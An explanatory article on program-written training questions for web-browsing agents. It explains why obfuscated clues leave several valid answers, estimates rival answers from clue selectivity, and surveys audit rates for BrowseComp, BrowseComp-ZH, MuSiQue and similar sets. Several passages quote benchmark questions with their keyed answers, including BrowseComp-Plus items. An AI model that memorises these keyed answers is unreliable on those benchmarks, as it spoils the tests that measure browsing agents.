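# Browsing-agent training questions that have more than one valid answer

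## How browsing questions are built from an answer, and what a unique answer means

A browsing agent is a language model that can query a search engine and open web pages. When given a question, it searches and reads repeatedly before answering. Developers train such agents on large collections of questions, each stored with one correct answer, called the keyed answer. Programs write most of these questions because having people write them is slow and expensive. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $571.80 for more than 50,000 program-written questions.

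A typical question describes a person, a work or an institution through several clues, or constraints, without naming it. The clues are deliberately vague because a precise one would let the agent find the answer with a single search. But several vague clues together may still fit more than one thing. A question meant to have one answer is underconstrained if it has several. An agent can then return an answer that meets every clue and still get no credit.

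### Writing the question from the answer

These questions are usually modelled on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025. According to the summary in *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's annotators started with a known fact and added qualifiers until that fact was the only solution. They then confirmed that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that strong models of the time failed to find it. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the annotators added more criteria. These checks all test difficulty. The only check on uniqueness in that summary is the annotator's own judgement that the qualifiers left one answer.

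Working backwards from an answer produces a question that is "hard to retrieve yet trivially verifiable" (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseComp-ZH*). One question in BrowseComp-ZH, their Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, asks for a well-known television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead is now married to a man from Huzhou, and whose first male lead appeared on the national Spring Festival Gala "six years later". The keyed answer is *Love of Parents*. A reader who has the title can check it by looking up three facts, but the question offers hardly anything to type into a search box to find it.

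*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 made about 75.3 tool calls to find a candidate answer and only 18 to verify one. A short answer also makes grading easier. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual successor, uses one brief answer per question so that the difficulty lies in finding it and graders have little to disagree about.

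Those 18 calls only check whether one candidate meets the clues. Proving that the answer is unique means showing that every other candidate fails, which for the Chinese drama would require going through the careers and marriages of a great many casts. That is a harder search than the original, because a solver can stop at the first entity that fits.

### The WebSailor pipeline

Programs follow the same reverse order. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, describe a pipeline from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that runs as follows:

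1. A query to Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, returns rare entities. One of them becomes the first node of a graph.
2. Search and page-visit tools collect text about that entity from the web.
3. From this text the pipeline extracts related entities and the relations that connect them, which become new nodes and edges.
4. With a certain probability the pipeline continues from a newly found entity; otherwise it goes back to an earlier node and expands that one. It repeats the extraction until the graph has a preset number of edges.
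5. It samples a subgraph, a small connected piece of the whole, and writes a question and an answer from the entities and relations in that piece.
6. It obfuscates the clues, replacing precise information with vaguer information.

The random element in the fourth step keeps the graph from becoming a simple chain, which an agent could follow link by link. (The successor pipeline, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *WebSailor-V2*, builds a denser graph with cycles and samples its subgraphs by random walk.)

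WebSailor obfuscates details by replacing a date with a period ("in the early 2010s"), a name with a hint ("an institution founded by someone with the initial 'F'"), or a figure with a bound ("a market share of less than 1%"). One finished question asks for a musical piece associated with a prominent South American capital. Its lyricist received a local civic honour early in this century, and its composer trained at a respected arts institution in western Colombia. The question doesn't name any person, city or school. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls on some of their questions, and that human researchers could not solve such problems within about two hours.

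Other pipelines gather the facts differently but share the last step. *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a page in a web archive, follows the page's hyperlinks, extracts the main entities and replaces each with a vague description before rewriting the question.

Difficulty checks can then push the clues further in the same direction. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek both found an answer easily, BrowseComp-ZH's annotators revised the question, for instance by adding implicit constraints or obscuring revealing words. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. If a solver gets the answer in too few steps, a repair model weakens or replaces the clues that were easy to search. Adding or weakening a clue can make a question harder, but adding one narrows the set of entities that fit, while weakening one widens it.

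### The satisfying set

Xia and colleagues give the definition that makes this exact. For a constraint c, let S(c) be the set of all entities that meet it. A question with constraints c₁ to cₙ then has the satisfying set

A = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ),

and the question has a unique answer when A contains exactly one entity. Their example combines three clues: a doctorate from Princeton in 1938, birth in London, a degree from Cambridge. Each fits many people, and the intersection is Alan Turing. Without the doctorate, A would contain every Londoner who ever graduated from Cambridge. Any member of A other than the keyed answer is a rival answer.

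Clues can also be nested. "A player of a team founded in 1966" contains the smaller question of which team is meant, so the set of possible players depends on the set of possible teams. *WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles both nesting and vagueness with set operations. It treats a date range as a union, so the people who played at some time between 2000 and 2010 are those who played in 2000, together with those who played in 2001, and so on through 2010.

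When a question writer obfuscates a question by replacing a clue c with a vaguer clue c′, the change can add valid answers but cannot remove any. Everything that meets c also meets c′, so S(c) is a subset of S(c′). The remaining clues are unchanged, so everything that satisfied the old question also satisfies the new one, including the keyed answer and any rivals. The new question may also have answers that meet c′ but not c.

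Building a question from its answer guarantees that the keyed answer fits the clues, but not that it is the only answer that does. Li and colleagues describe WebSailor's guarantee the same way, conceding that the answer may not be unique.

A clue can be true and still rule out almost no one, as a worked example from Tao and colleagues shows. The question asks for players of an East German football team, founded in 1966, who played in the 2004–05 season and were "born in 90s". The team is Berliner FC Dynamo, and the listed answers begin with Robert Rudwaleit and Danny Kukulies and end in an ellipsis. In the formula for this question, the birth clue is a union over every year from 1900 to 1999. Read that way, it excludes practically nobody who was playing professional football in 2004. The question works as an exercise in listing a set, but it would be underconstrained if it were stored with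 Rudwaleit as the only correct answer.

Building a question from its answer guarantees that the answer fits the clues only under certain conditions. The clues must state what is true of the answer and be joined by "and" or "or". Widening a clue that contains a negation or a superlative can exclude the original answer. For example, if "the oldest player of this team" becomes "the oldest player of a team from this region", the original player may no longer fit. The facts behind the clues must also be correct. *WebSailor* gives "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, as the answer to the question about the South American capital. This looks like an error, and if the same pairing was used in training, the keyed answer would not fit the clues.

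### Unique in the graph, unique on the web

A question's satisfying set depends on which entities count as candidates. Three vague clues may well single out one entity in a sampled graph of a few dozen nodes. But the agent answering the question searches the web, where everything anybody has written about is a candidate. The graph may contain only part of the web's satisfying set, so a question with one valid answer in the graph can have fifty on the web.

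The way these graphs grow makes the gap hard to notice. A pipeline adds an entity because it is connected to one already in the graph, but a rival answer only has to match the keyed answer on the points the clues mention. A second song about a second capital can do that without sharing any link with the first. Xia and colleagues' pipeline has the same problem with web pages. It selects clues from the answer's own page, choosing claims that should together determine the answer, but a page about Turing doesn't list who else those claims are true of.

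Several published checks are limited to the material supplied to the model. Xia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the pages behind each question, mixed with distractor documents, and asked it to derive the answer. They discarded questions that it answered wrongly, could not solve or found to have several possible answers. They say this step effectively prevents "underdetermined" questions, their term for underconstrained ones, but it can catch only rival answers that appear in the supplied pages. Du and colleagues give a strong model the content of the entity subgraph and keep the question if the model derives the keyed answer. This catches broken reasoning paths, as intended, but cannot detect rival answers on the web outside the subgraph. Their difficulty check requires the same model to fail to give the keyed answer from memory, without tools. If the model gives a valid rival answer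 instead, that counts as a failure and the question is kept.

Pang and colleagues explicitly require each core clue to fit at least a minimum number of candidates, and all core clues together to fit only the target. A separate verifier then searches for another entity that also fits. This check targets the right set of entities, but failing to find another match is weaker evidence of uniqueness than a proof.

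*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents, so that every agent searches the same material. An agent limited to that corpus can find evidence for another valid answer only if the corpus includes pages about it. The same question can therefore have one findable answer in the corpus and several on the live web.

### Rollouts, the judge and the reward

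A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first search to the final answer. In WebSailor, a rollout repeats a cycle of a written thought, a tool call and the result of that call, up to a limit of 30 tool calls. The model being trained (the policy) produces many rollouts, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce rollouts like those that received a reward.

To assign the reward, a second language model, the judge, compares the agent's final answer with the keyed answer. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge when they evaluate agents. The judge compares the meaning of the two short strings and does not check whether the agent's answer meets the clues. In the simplest scheme, which Xia and colleagues use, the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and properly formatted and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues give the answer a weight of 0.9 and the format a weight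 of 0.1. Under both schemes, a well-documented alternative answer gets the same reward as a wild guess in the same format. A valid answer marked wrong in this way is a false negative. It also affects the other rollouts on that question, because both teams score each rollout relative to the rest. Xia and colleagues train with GRPO, and WebSailor's algorithm, DUPO, borrows this relative scoring from it.

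Both groups first fine-tune the model on example rollouts, keeping only those that end in the correct answer, which in practice means the stored one. This excludes any rollout that reached a different valid answer, even if its research was faultless.

### Rivals, aliases and differences of granularity

A mismatch between an answer and the key doesn't always mean the question is underconstrained. *A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports running search agents on existing question sets and collecting answers that differed from the key but were supported by evidence. Its examples come from ordinary multi-step questions that nobody had deliberately obfuscated, and they clearly distinguish mismatches caused by underconstrained questions from those with other causes.

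One question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer is Rodney Crowell, who has released records on several labels. The key has Warner Music Group, parent of Warner Bros. Records. An agent that goes by his releases on Columbia arrives at Sony Music Entertainment. These are two companies, both meet the question as worded, and so Sony is a true rival. Vagueness is not even to blame here. The question treats "the record label of" a musician as if it picked out one thing, and the surplus at that middle step carries through to the end. (It need not always do so: two candidate labels with the same owner would have left a single answer.)

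A question still has a unique answer if that answer can be written in more than one way. "NDZ" and "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma" are the same person, and "five" and "5" are the same number, so the satisfying set has one member and the question needs no repair. If the agent loses its reward for writing the answer differently, the grading is at fault. Strict string matching routinely makes this mistake, but a competent judge should seldom make it.

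Answers that differ only in granularity fall in between. One question asks where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died. The key has Constantinople, but the agent may answer Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Both answers correctly locate the same death at different scales. Another question asks for the home country of a nineteenth-century prince's mother. The key has Germany, and the alternative is Württemberg, a state that later merged into Germany. Here the more specific answer is arguably better. A judge could reasonably rule either way on such pairs, so the reward may depend more on the judge's prompt than on the agent's research. Asking "in which city" instead of "where" would settle the first case without a new clue.

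A workable test for vetting questions is whether both answers can be true of the same fact. Constantinople and the palace pass this test, but Warner and Sony don't. Zhang and colleagues merge aliases before counting, but they call both rival answers and differences in granularity "alternative answers", so their counts of ambiguous questions include both.

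## Estimating how many entities fit a set of vague clues

Obfuscating a clue may add no valid answers or thousands of them. A question writer can estimate the number before running any search by asking how many entities could be the answer at all and what share of them meets each clue. That share is the clue's selectivity, and a smaller share means a tighter clue. If one footballer in forty meets a clue, its selectivity is 1/40. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use the number of candidates that remain after applying a clue or a group of clues. Dividing that number by the total number of candidates gives the share.

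### The estimate

Suppose there are N candidates and the clues have selectivities s₁ to sₙ. If the clues are independent, meeting one makes a candidate neither more nor less likely to meet another. The share of candidates that meets all of them is then the product p = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ. The keyed answer fits by construction. Each of the other N − 1 candidates fits with probability p, so the expected number of rival answers is about

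λ = N × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

The chance that no rival exists is (1 − p)^(N−1), which is close to e^(−λ) when p is small. The chance of a unique answer is about 95% when λ is 0.05, 37% when λ is 1, and 5% when λ is 3.

The following example uses invented figures. There are 200,000 footballers, and the question describes one of them by birth, club and origin.

| | Exact clue | Vague clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
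| Birth | year (1/80) | decade (1/8) |
| Club | name (1/500) | type of city the club is in (1/20) |
| Origin | nationality (1/40) | continent (1/4) |
| Expected rivals, λ | 0.125 | about 312 |
| Chance of a unique answer | 88% | practically zero |

The three changes widen the clues by factors of 10, 25 and 10. Because these factors multiply, the expected number of rivals rises by a factor of 2,500, even though no single change looks drastic.

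Suppose the writer now adds a clue that only one footballer in 300 meets. This lowers λ to 1.04 and raises the chance of a unique answer to only 35%. There is a 37% chance of exactly one rival and a 28% chance of two or more. Reaching 95% would instead require a clue with a selectivity of about 1/6,250, or several clues whose selectivities multiply to that.

The same arithmetic shows how many weak clues a question needs. Deng and colleagues want facts that identify the answer together but reveal little on their own. If every clue is as broad as a birth decade (1/8), a question about 200,000 footballers needs eight independent clues to bring λ below 0.05. With 48 million candidates, it needs only ten. A question with three or four clues this broad is almost certainly underconstrained.

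### Where the selectivities come from

A database can supply real figures for how many entities fit a clue. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) builds questions on a frozen copy of Wikidata with about 48 million entities and counts the entities that meet each clue. For example, 2,331 entities, or about one in 20,600, took part in the 24 Hours of Le Mans, a motor race. But if the question asks for a racing driver, N should be the number of racing drivers, and the selectivity should be the share of drivers who took part. Applying 1/20,600 to a pool of drivers would make the question look far more likely to have a single answer than it is.

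Counts from a database are probably too low for a question about the web, which has more candidates. λ is proportional to N, so if the database lists only half of the real candidates, the true λ is twice the estimate.

A writer should also estimate a clue's selectivity from the share of entities that have the particular value in the question, rather than from an average across values. If footballers come from 40 countries, the average country's share is 1/40, but a pipeline that picks its answers at random will more often pick someone from a country with many footballers. Suppose four countries each supply an eighth of the players and the other 36 share the rest equally. The average selectivity of a randomly chosen player's nationality is then about 1/14, which makes λ nearly three times as large as an estimate based on 1/40.

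### When clues depend on each other

Real clues are seldom independent, so the second factor in the product should be the share of candidates meeting the second clue among those that meet the first. The third factor should be the share meeting the third clue among those that meet the first two, and so on.

Suppose the continent in the invented example is South America, and the added clue with selectivity 1/300 is a medal from the South American youth championship. Only South Americans can win one, so the medal clue partly repeats the continent clue. South Americans are a quarter of all footballers, so the share of medallists among them is 4/300, or 1/75. This raises λ from 1.04 to 4.2 and lowers the chance of a unique answer from 35% to under 2%.

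Clues that seldom go together have the opposite effect. If the added clue is a season in the Icelandic league, perhaps one footballer in 300 meets it, but only one South American footballer in 3,000. λ falls to about 0.1, and the chance of a unique answer rises to 90%. An unlikely combination of ordinary facts can therefore identify someone better than a rare fact that follows from the other clues.

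Overestimating how much the clues narrow the set of matches is probably the more common mistake when a program takes them all from one page, because the facts about a person tend to be related. For example, somebody who studied in a city is more likely to have worked there and to have won a local prize.

Xia and colleagues exclude the extreme case with a rule that when their pipeline picks several clues for one entity, the set of entities meeting one clue may not contain the set meeting another. They introduced the rule to stop a single clue from giving the answer away. If one clue fits only the answer, every other clue's set contains that answer too, so the rule rejects the combination. The rule also rejects the medal, because every medallist is South American. It would accept a season in the Argentine league, which is nearly as redundant, because a few players there come from other continents.

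A query can count the entities in a database that meet all the clues at once, so there is no need to assume the clues are independent. Chenene and colleagues run such a query whenever they replace a name with a group of one to three clues. The whole question must return only the intended answer, and it must return at least two answers if any one of the new clues is removed. Among the groups that pass, they rank larger groups first and then those with broader clues.

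Because the second requirement ensures that every new clue matters, the question may have another valid answer if the model that turns the clues into prose drops even one of them. A second model checks that the prose states every clue, but Chenene and colleagues have no human estimate of how much is lost in the rewriting.

### Branching through intermediate entities

Many clues describe the answer through something else, such as a player's club or a race's venue. If that description is vague, each club or venue that fits it adds its own candidates. In the invented example, 400 players remain if the question names the club. If it gives only the type of city the club is in, 10,000 remain, which is equivalent to 25 clubs of that size. If the question also hides the country, and six countries fit the description with 25 such clubs each, 60,000 players remain.

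In general, if m intermediates fit and each leads to b possible answers, there are about m × b candidates before the remaining clues apply. Each further vague step in the chain multiplies the count by another factor. Different branches can also lead to the same answer. If the question had asked for the country and all 25 clubs were in the same country, there would still be only one answer.

Where the branches don't merge, a later clue has to constrain them all. Chenene and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the race at the Circuit de Monaco in the 1986 Formula One World Championship. Their pipeline removes the circuit's name and describes it as a street circuit used for motor racing. That description alone would allow any race on any such circuit in any year. The season clue applies to the race itself, so it reduces the number of candidates in every branch.

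But it doesn't cut them down to one, because the 1986 championship also held races on street circuits in Detroit and Adelaide. An agent searching the web would find three valid answers to the question at this stage. The example may be a simplified illustration. If it did pass the uniqueness query, the database must lack data that would have made the other two races match, such as the type of circuit in Detroit.

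A question can also tie branches together by requiring a relation between two intermediates. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), from the AI Agent Team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO, describes a pipeline that favors parts of the graph where two entities attached to the same parent are also related to each other. The question can then require that relation. If each of the two descriptions fits 50 entities, there are 2,500 possible pairs. If only one pair in 500 has the required relation, five remain.

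Pang and colleagues deliberately allow some branching. They apply their explicit uniqueness test to the first layer of clues, which describe the answer directly. A deeper layer need not identify its own entity, so the agent has to keep several candidates open and test them against clues from other layers. They state that all the clues in the finished question together identify the answer. Obfuscation makes this harder to guarantee, because once a first-layer clue refers to "an institute" instead of naming it, the first layer may no longer single out the answer, and the deeper clues then have to rule out the other candidates.

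### Clues too weak to fix one answer

Xia and colleagues contrast underdetermined questions, whose clues fit more than one answer, with overdetermined ones, in which one or a few clues already give the answer and the agent can ignore the rest. Correcting either fault can cause the other, because making a revealing clue vaguer lets in more candidates, and making a weak clue more specific may create a shortcut.

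To prevent underdetermined questions, the pipeline adds facts. The Planner agent looks for an entity that its clues do not yet uniquely identify, and the Browser agent takes more facts from that entity's page. The Planner writes the question once the structure is complex enough and every entity has sufficient clues. But the agents judge whether the clues are sufficient from the entity's own page, which does not show what other entities fit the same clues.

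One of their published examples shows how weak the result can be. The question asks for a bird species that has three subspecies, is generally no more than six inches long, and was named by a person who worked under his father between 1818 and 1824 and married a British artist. The keyed answer is the russet sparrow, named by the nineteenth-century ornithologist John Gould.

The clues about the job and the marriage identify Gould well, but they apply equally to every bird he named, and he named hundreds. Only the number of subspecies and the body length can separate one of his birds from another. If he named 300 species, a tenth of them have three subspecies, and a third of those are small enough, then ten birds fit. These numbers are guesses, but halving both shares still leaves two or three birds. The question therefore probably has more than one valid answer, even though two of its four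 clues are quite specific.

The question needs a more specific fact about the sparrow, such as the year Gould described it. More detail about Gould would not help. A writer can catch this fault by estimating λ separately for each entity in the chain, using only the clues that apply to that entity. The candidates for Gould are people who named birds, and the candidates for the sparrow are the birds Gould named.

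### How far each kind of obfuscation widens the set

*Search More, Think Less* gives its obfuscating model a list of strategies: blurring a time, a name, a quantity or a concept, deleting a condition, or combining several light changes. Each strategy multiplies λ by the new selectivity divided by the old one. In the table, the 1863 example comes from Deng and colleagues, and the other examples for time, name and quantity come from *Search More, Think Less*. The figures for concepts and deletion use the invented footballers.

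| Kind | Change | Effect on the number of entities that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 1949 → the late 1940s | about 5 times as many |
| Time | 1863 → the second half of the nineteenth century | about 50 times as many |
| Name | Steve Jobs → a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose name starts with "S" | unknown, perhaps hundreds of times as many |
| Quantity | two Nobel Prizes → more than one | hardly any more |
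| Concept | nationality → continent | 10 times as many |
| Deletion | birth year, club or nationality removed | 80, 500 or 40 times as many |

Time is the easiest to control because the writer can count the years. The factors of 5 and 50 assume that candidates are spread evenly over the period, and they would be larger if the original year had unusually few.

The effect of replacing a name with a description is much harder to judge, because the description doesn't show how many people it fits. Steve Jobs founded a handful of companies, but the vaguer clue fits every company founded by any Silicon Valley entrepreneur with the right initial.

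The initial "S" is also a problem because it could refer to the first name or the surname, and the surname reading excludes Jobs himself. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), which tests whether models can ask for missing information, distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from underspecification. An ambiguous problem has several readings, each of which can be solved, while an underspecified one lacks the information to settle the answer even under a single reading. The estimate of λ covers only underspecification, so a writer has to settle what a clue means before counting the entities that fit it.

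The effect of making a quantity vague depends on where the figure lies in the range of possible values. Up to 2025, five people and the UN refugee agency had won exactly two Nobel Prizes. Changing "twice" to "more than once" adds only the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has won three, so a question that asks for a person still has five candidates. WebSailor's clue about a market share below 1% fits most firms in a typical market, so it rules out few candidates.

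Deleting a clue admits at least as many entities as any vaguer wording of it would. *Search More, Think Less* recommends deleting conditions that are "redundant or overly revealing". Removing a redundant clue adds no rivals because the remaining clues already imply it, but removing a revealing clue, which few entities meet, can add hundreds. Combining light changes can also be risky, since three changes that each widen a clue fivefold raise λ by a factor of 125.

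When Du and colleagues replace names with vague descriptions, they keep the links between the entities. Each replacement increases the number of entities that could fit by an unknown factor, and only the links narrow the possibilities. Another answer exists if the web contains a different group of entities that fit the same descriptions and have the same links. This is unlikely when the links are dense, but a short chain such as "a writer from a coastal town who taught at a university" could fit many groups.

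*Search More, Think Less* accompanies its strategies with a check in which a model reads the description and tries to name the entity without searching. If the model names the keyed answer, the pipeline restructures or blurs the question and tries again, for at most five rounds. This check does not measure how many entities fit the description. The model may fail because finding the answer requires a search, or because hundreds of entities fit. Naming another entity that fits also counts as a failure, as it does in Du and colleagues' difficulty check.

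### Which clue to blur and which to leave exact

*Search More, Think Less* has its model obfuscate one condition at a time, choosing the one "that most reduces certainty". This makes the question harder to guess, but it also weakens the clue that ruled out the most other entities.

Leaving that clue unchanged can also let an agent find the answer just by searching for it, as two test cases from Deng and colleagues show. One question gives four facts about a year, including a US television network's first regular colour programming in late June. An agent searched for that fact alone, and the first results pointed to the correct year, 1951. Another question, about a union leader, included his statement that people wanted to work, not protest. The agent searched for the phrase almost word for word, and the results named him.

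A clue that excludes many entities doesn't necessarily make the answer easy to find by searching. In the invented example, the exact birth year excludes 79 of every 80 candidates but leaves 2,500 footballers, so typing it into a search engine won't produce the right one. The club's name may lead straight to a squad list. Blurring the year would add possible answers without making the search much harder, so it is better to leave the year exact and disguise the club.

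A writer can disguise a clue without making it fit more entities. For example, the writer can replace the club's name with a description that fits only that club but takes a separate search to resolve. The facts about Gould's job and marriage disguise his name in the same way. Deng and colleagues also use arithmetic encoding to disguise exact values. If the calculation leads back to the original number, the clue fits no additional entities.

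If the writer keeps the birth year, replaces the club's name with such a description and blurs only the nationality to a continent, λ is 1.25. One more independent clue with a selectivity of 1/25 lowers it to 0.05. With all three clues blurred, the extra clue would need a selectivity of 1/6,250 to reach 0.05, and a fact that rare is likely to be a shortcut itself. The club description needs its own estimate, with clubs as the candidates, because a second club of the same size that fits it would double the number of players to consider.

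## How often published question sets contain rival answers

To estimate λ, a question writer usually has to guess some of the selectivities. Counts of rival answers in finished question sets offer a check on those guesses. Several teams have looked for extra answers in their own or other people's questions, and found them in anywhere from about 1% to 28% of questions. Much of this spread comes from how hard each team looked and what it accepted as a second answer.

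### Questions written by people

The most direct figure comes from BrowseComp-ZH. Ten annotators, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, wrote 480 draft questions, which Zhou and colleagues checked in two stages. In the first stage, annotators tried to answer one another's questions using search engines but no language models. The team dropped 76 questions as too easy because annotators found the answers within ten minutes.

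The second stage tested the remaining 404 questions for uniqueness. Several AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research agent, Perplexity, Doubao, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each question and gave their reasoning. Annotators then checked whether any answer that differed from the key also met every condition. The team rejected the 115 questions (28%) that had such an answer, and the other 289 became the benchmark.

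The 28% failure rate comes from experienced annotators who were trying to write questions with only one answer. They were instructed to do this by combining different kinds of conditions, such as time and place. If every question had the same λ, this rate would correspond to a λ of about 0.33, or one expected rival for every three questions. More likely, many questions had a λ close to zero and a smaller number had a much higher one.

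The true share of underconstrained questions among the 404 was probably higher. Annotators could examine a rival answer only if one of the AI systems proposed it, and these systems often failed. On the final 289 questions, OpenAI's agent gave the keyed answer 42.9% of the time and Doubao 26.0%. A question passed if the systems found no valid answer or found only the keyed one. If the check caught seven in ten underconstrained questions, which is a guess, the 404 included about 164 of them. Removing every one it caught would still have left 49 in the published benchmark, or 17% of it.

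Some of the 115 questions may not have had a true rival answer. An alternative counted if it was accurate, verifiable and specific enough. This rule should have excluded an answer that was just a less specific version of the answer key, but perhaps not one that was more specific.

BrowseComp, the English original, appears to have far fewer underconstrained questions. When Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, they had 14 student annotators check, for 1,005 BrowseComp questions, whether a set of documents supported each clue and the answer in the key. The team removed 13 questions (1.3%) because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. One of them asks for the username of the person who wrote a particular story on an internet forum, and the key lists only one of the three usernames the story credits.

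These annotators were confirming the keyed answer. They could notice a rival if it appeared in the documents they were reading, as the other two usernames probably did, but they had no reason to look for a different forum story that also fit the question. The 1.3% therefore includes only problems they happened to notice, and it is little guide to how many they would have found by searching. The 13 also include questions where the expected form of the answer was unclear.

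Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, later looked for other answers to 200 questions drawn at random from the 830 in BrowseComp-Plus. A model repeatedly proposed answers and checked each one against every clue, and two of the researchers independently inspected the questions it flagged. They counted a question as faulty only if both agreed, and they confirmed ten.

Four of the ten have a clue that is false of the keyed answer. For example, a question about a mosque says that a nearby hospital opened after 1930, but the hospital already existed before 1927. Read strictly, the keyed answer is not in the satisfying set of such a question at all. The other six have more than one acceptable answer according to Zhao and colleagues, but only three of these have a true rival:

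- One question asks for the title of a book about an addictive substance made from a flower. The author's collection changed hands between 2000 and 2020, and two people with the same surname paid for the purchase. The clues lead to Barbara Hodgson, who wrote two books that fit, *In the Arms of Morpheus* and *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon*. The key has only the first.
- Another question follows a series of clues about e-sports to a player known as Teddy and asks which team he was previously on. The key has Jin Air Green Wings, but he had also played for Ever8 Winners and for a team listed as Seoul.
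- The third gives six facts about a researcher who wrote about extracting an element from a certain organism. The key has Jacek Rojowski, but Bożena Muszyńska also fits. Both have published on the mineral content of mushrooms.

As with the russet sparrow, the clues in the first two questions identify a person well but don't establish which of that person's books or teams is meant. The third question has many clues, but they are probably far from independent. They include a preference for microwave digestion, the size of the flasks and a remark that mushrooms are good for health, all of which researchers on the same subject are likely to share.

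The other three of the six questions each concern a single entity with more than one name. A pastor appears in different sources as Eno Ebele Jerry and Eno Ebele Eze, and a field is called both Peaceful Valley and Peaceful Valley Gardens. The third question asks for the first name of the geologist Muhammad Sadiq Malkani, and the answer in the key is "Sadiq". This question is harder to classify because there is only one geologist, but the question asks for a name, and "Muhammad" is a different name from "Sadiq".

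Three of the 200 audited questions had a true rival answer, a rate of 1.5%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.3% to 4.3%. At a rate of 1.5%, about 12 of the full 830 questions would have a true rival, roughly as many as Chen and colleagues had already removed for ambiguity. The audit could also have missed rivals, because it relied on the model to propose them and the model could search only the benchmark's fixed corpus.

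Even a few incomplete answer keys can affect a comparison between agents. With GPT-5-mini on these 200 questions, Zhao and colleagues' method scored 60.5% and the two closest alternatives each scored 59.5%, a difference of two questions. The six questions with incomplete keys could have reversed that order, but the team corrected the keys before scoring.

The 28% figure for BrowseComp-ZH and the 1.5% figure for BrowseComp come from different kinds of checks, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of how careful each set's writers were. Zhou and colleagues checked drafts with agents, most of which could search the live web. Zhao and colleagues checked questions that had already passed two rounds of review, using a corpus that may not contain the pages needed to support a rival answer. Li and colleagues, who trained WebSailor, also write that BrowseComp has questions without a single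 definitive answer, but they don't count them.

### Multi-hop questions that nobody obfuscated

The largest counts come from ordinary question-answering sets. Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative answers in the training questions of three of them, and found some for 27.6% of the questions in MuSiQue (5,498 of 19,938), 19.3% in Natural Questions, or NQ (2,899 of 15,000), and 7.2% in 2Wiki (1,076 of 15,000). MuSiQue and 2Wiki questions are multi-hop, meaning the solver must combine several facts, while NQ questions usually need only one.

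An alternative answer counted only if at least three of four verifier models rated it as supported by the evidence an agent had collected. People who reviewed 100 of the accepted answers agreed with 96. Verification reduced the share of questions with at least one candidate answer that differed from the key from 68%, after the first filters, to 19%. With a more lenient verifier, the reported rate of ambiguity in the same questions would have been much higher.

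The rates also vary between a set's training and evaluation questions. Using answers from other search models, Zhang and colleagues found alternatives for 19.7% of MuSiQue's evaluation questions, compared with 27.6% in training. For 2Wiki, the evaluation figure was 8.6%, slightly above the training rate. Two other evaluation sets, HotpotQA and Bamboogle, had rates of 11.1% and 8% (ten of Bamboogle's 125 questions).

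These figures give only a rough idea of what to expect from obfuscated browsing questions. Most of the MuSiQue, NQ and 2Wiki questions have few clues, and nobody made those clues vague on purpose. A browsing question has more clues, but each is broader, so rival answers could be more or less common. The agents also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far fewer candidate answers than the web.

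In three of the seven examples that Zhang and colleagues publish, the alternative answer differs from the key only in how specific it is. One of these questions asks where the director of the film *Wine of Morning* works. The key is Bob Jones University, and the alternative is Unusual Films, the university's production company. The team chose the seven examples to illustrate different causes of ambiguity, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 27.6% are true rivals.

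Some of the questions resemble deliberately obfuscated ones because they use a description in place of a name. One from MuSiQue asks who ranked a certain philosopher among the greatest thinkers, identifying him only as "the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy". That description fits more than one philosopher. The answer is George Sarton, as the key has it, if the philosopher is Avicenna, but Oliver Leaman if he is Mulla Sadra.

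Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to MuSiQue and 2Wiki and found nearly four times as much ambiguity in MuSiQue. This comparison may be more useful to a question writer than any single rate. Both sets contain multi-hop questions with one keyed answer, so how the questions are put together can greatly affect ambiguity even before anyone obfuscates a clue, and a rate from one pipeline is a poor guide to another.

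### Questions written by programs

Pipelines such as WebSailor's produce thousands of questions, but the published evidence that each has a unique answer is weak. Li and colleagues tested WebSailor's questions before filtering them, and found pass rates of 47.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 38.9% for DeepSeek-R1. On the training questions of WebDancer, an earlier web agent, the same models reached 90.2% and 84.4%. After inspecting questions by hand, Li and colleagues concluded that the low pass rates were partly because the questions were difficult and partly because some lacked a unique answer. They don't report how many lacked one.

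Pass rates don't show how many questions have rival answers, because an agent fails whether it returns a rival answer or finds nothing. The two models scored only 26.3% and 9.5% even on BrowseComp, where people wrote the questions and tried to make the answers unique.

An agent can also pass an underconstrained question by happening to return the keyed answer. If every question in a set had exactly one rival, as easy to find as the keyed answer, an agent that always found a valid answer would pass 50% of the time, slightly above o4-mini's 47.3%. A set of hard questions with no rivals could produce the same 47.3%. That pass rate rules out only the extreme case in which more than about 53% of the questions have so many rivals that the agent almost never returns the keyed answer.

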